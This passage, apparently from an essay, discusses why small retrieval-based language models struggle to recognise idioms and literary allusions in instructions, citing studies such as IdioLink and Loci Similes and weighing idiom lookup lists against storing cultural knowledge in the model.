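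Those figures are somewhat too low, since an expert accepted seven of 30 verses counted as wrong as reasonable sources. But other studies have found the same weakness. In *'The Order in the Horse's Heart'*, the word-matching stages caused about 94% of the system's misses in one catalogue of McCarthy allusions. *Loci Similes* (2026), a study of Latin literature, reports that echoes of only two or three words remain difficult. One model missed "nosce te" ("know yourself") because the rest of the passage was about something else. A quotation in an instruction is often just as short and surrounded by unrelated text.

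A model that looks facts up can still misread an idiom it doesn't know if the literal meaning also makes sense. Suppose a manager at a fish wholesaler writes, "Put the salmon order on ice until Thursday." This could mean postponing the order or keeping the fish cold. A model that doesn't know the idiom has no reason to look it up, so it follows the literal meaning and has someone fetch ice. "Put the Leeds contract on ice" might be odd enough for the model to check a dictionary, because chilling a contract makes no sense.

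*IdioLink* (Golan Hashiloni, Fadlon and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 retrieval models on 107 English idioms that people also use literally. Given a sentence, a model had to find other texts that expressed the same meaning as the idiom in it. Pointing the model to the idiom and basing the search on that phrase, instead of the whole sentence, raised the share of correct results by an average of 22 percentage points. A small model could point its own search engine to the phrase in the same way, but only if it had already identified the phrase as a possible idiom.

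### What the model would still have to store

Searching for every question worked for Liu and colleagues because all their test questions called for facts. But an instruction doesn't show which of its words need explaining. A 40-word instruction contains 114 phrases of two to four words, and looking up each one would cancel much of the saving from using a small model.

A simpler method would be to have an ordinary program compare each instruction with a list of idioms and famous quotations and add the meaning of any match to the prompt, so the model wouldn't have to identify the reference itself. This would catch "on ice" and "There is a tide". But it would also add the figurative meaning to "Put the champagne on ice", which could mislead a model that already tends to read literal phrases figuratively. It would also miss reworded allusions. If an employee asks for a memo that calls the directors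 "honourable people, every one of them", the program would find no match because Shakespeare's wording is different, and a model that doesn't recognise Antony's sarcasm will write sincere praise.

Alternatively, cultural and literary knowledge could be part of Karpathy's basic curriculum. The model might not need much of it. Hirsch observed that the knowledge readers rely on is usually hazy, and a hazy memory is enough to start a search. A model could store the fact that Antony calls his enemies honourable without meaning it, and look up the speech when it needs the details.

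Even so, the list would be long. A model can't reliably work out the meaning of an idiom from other things it knows, just as it can't work out the year a company was founded. Many references are also obscure, like most of those in MemeBench. Karpathy would leave esoteric knowledge out of the model, but the model may need that knowledge to realise that it should look up an obscure allusion.
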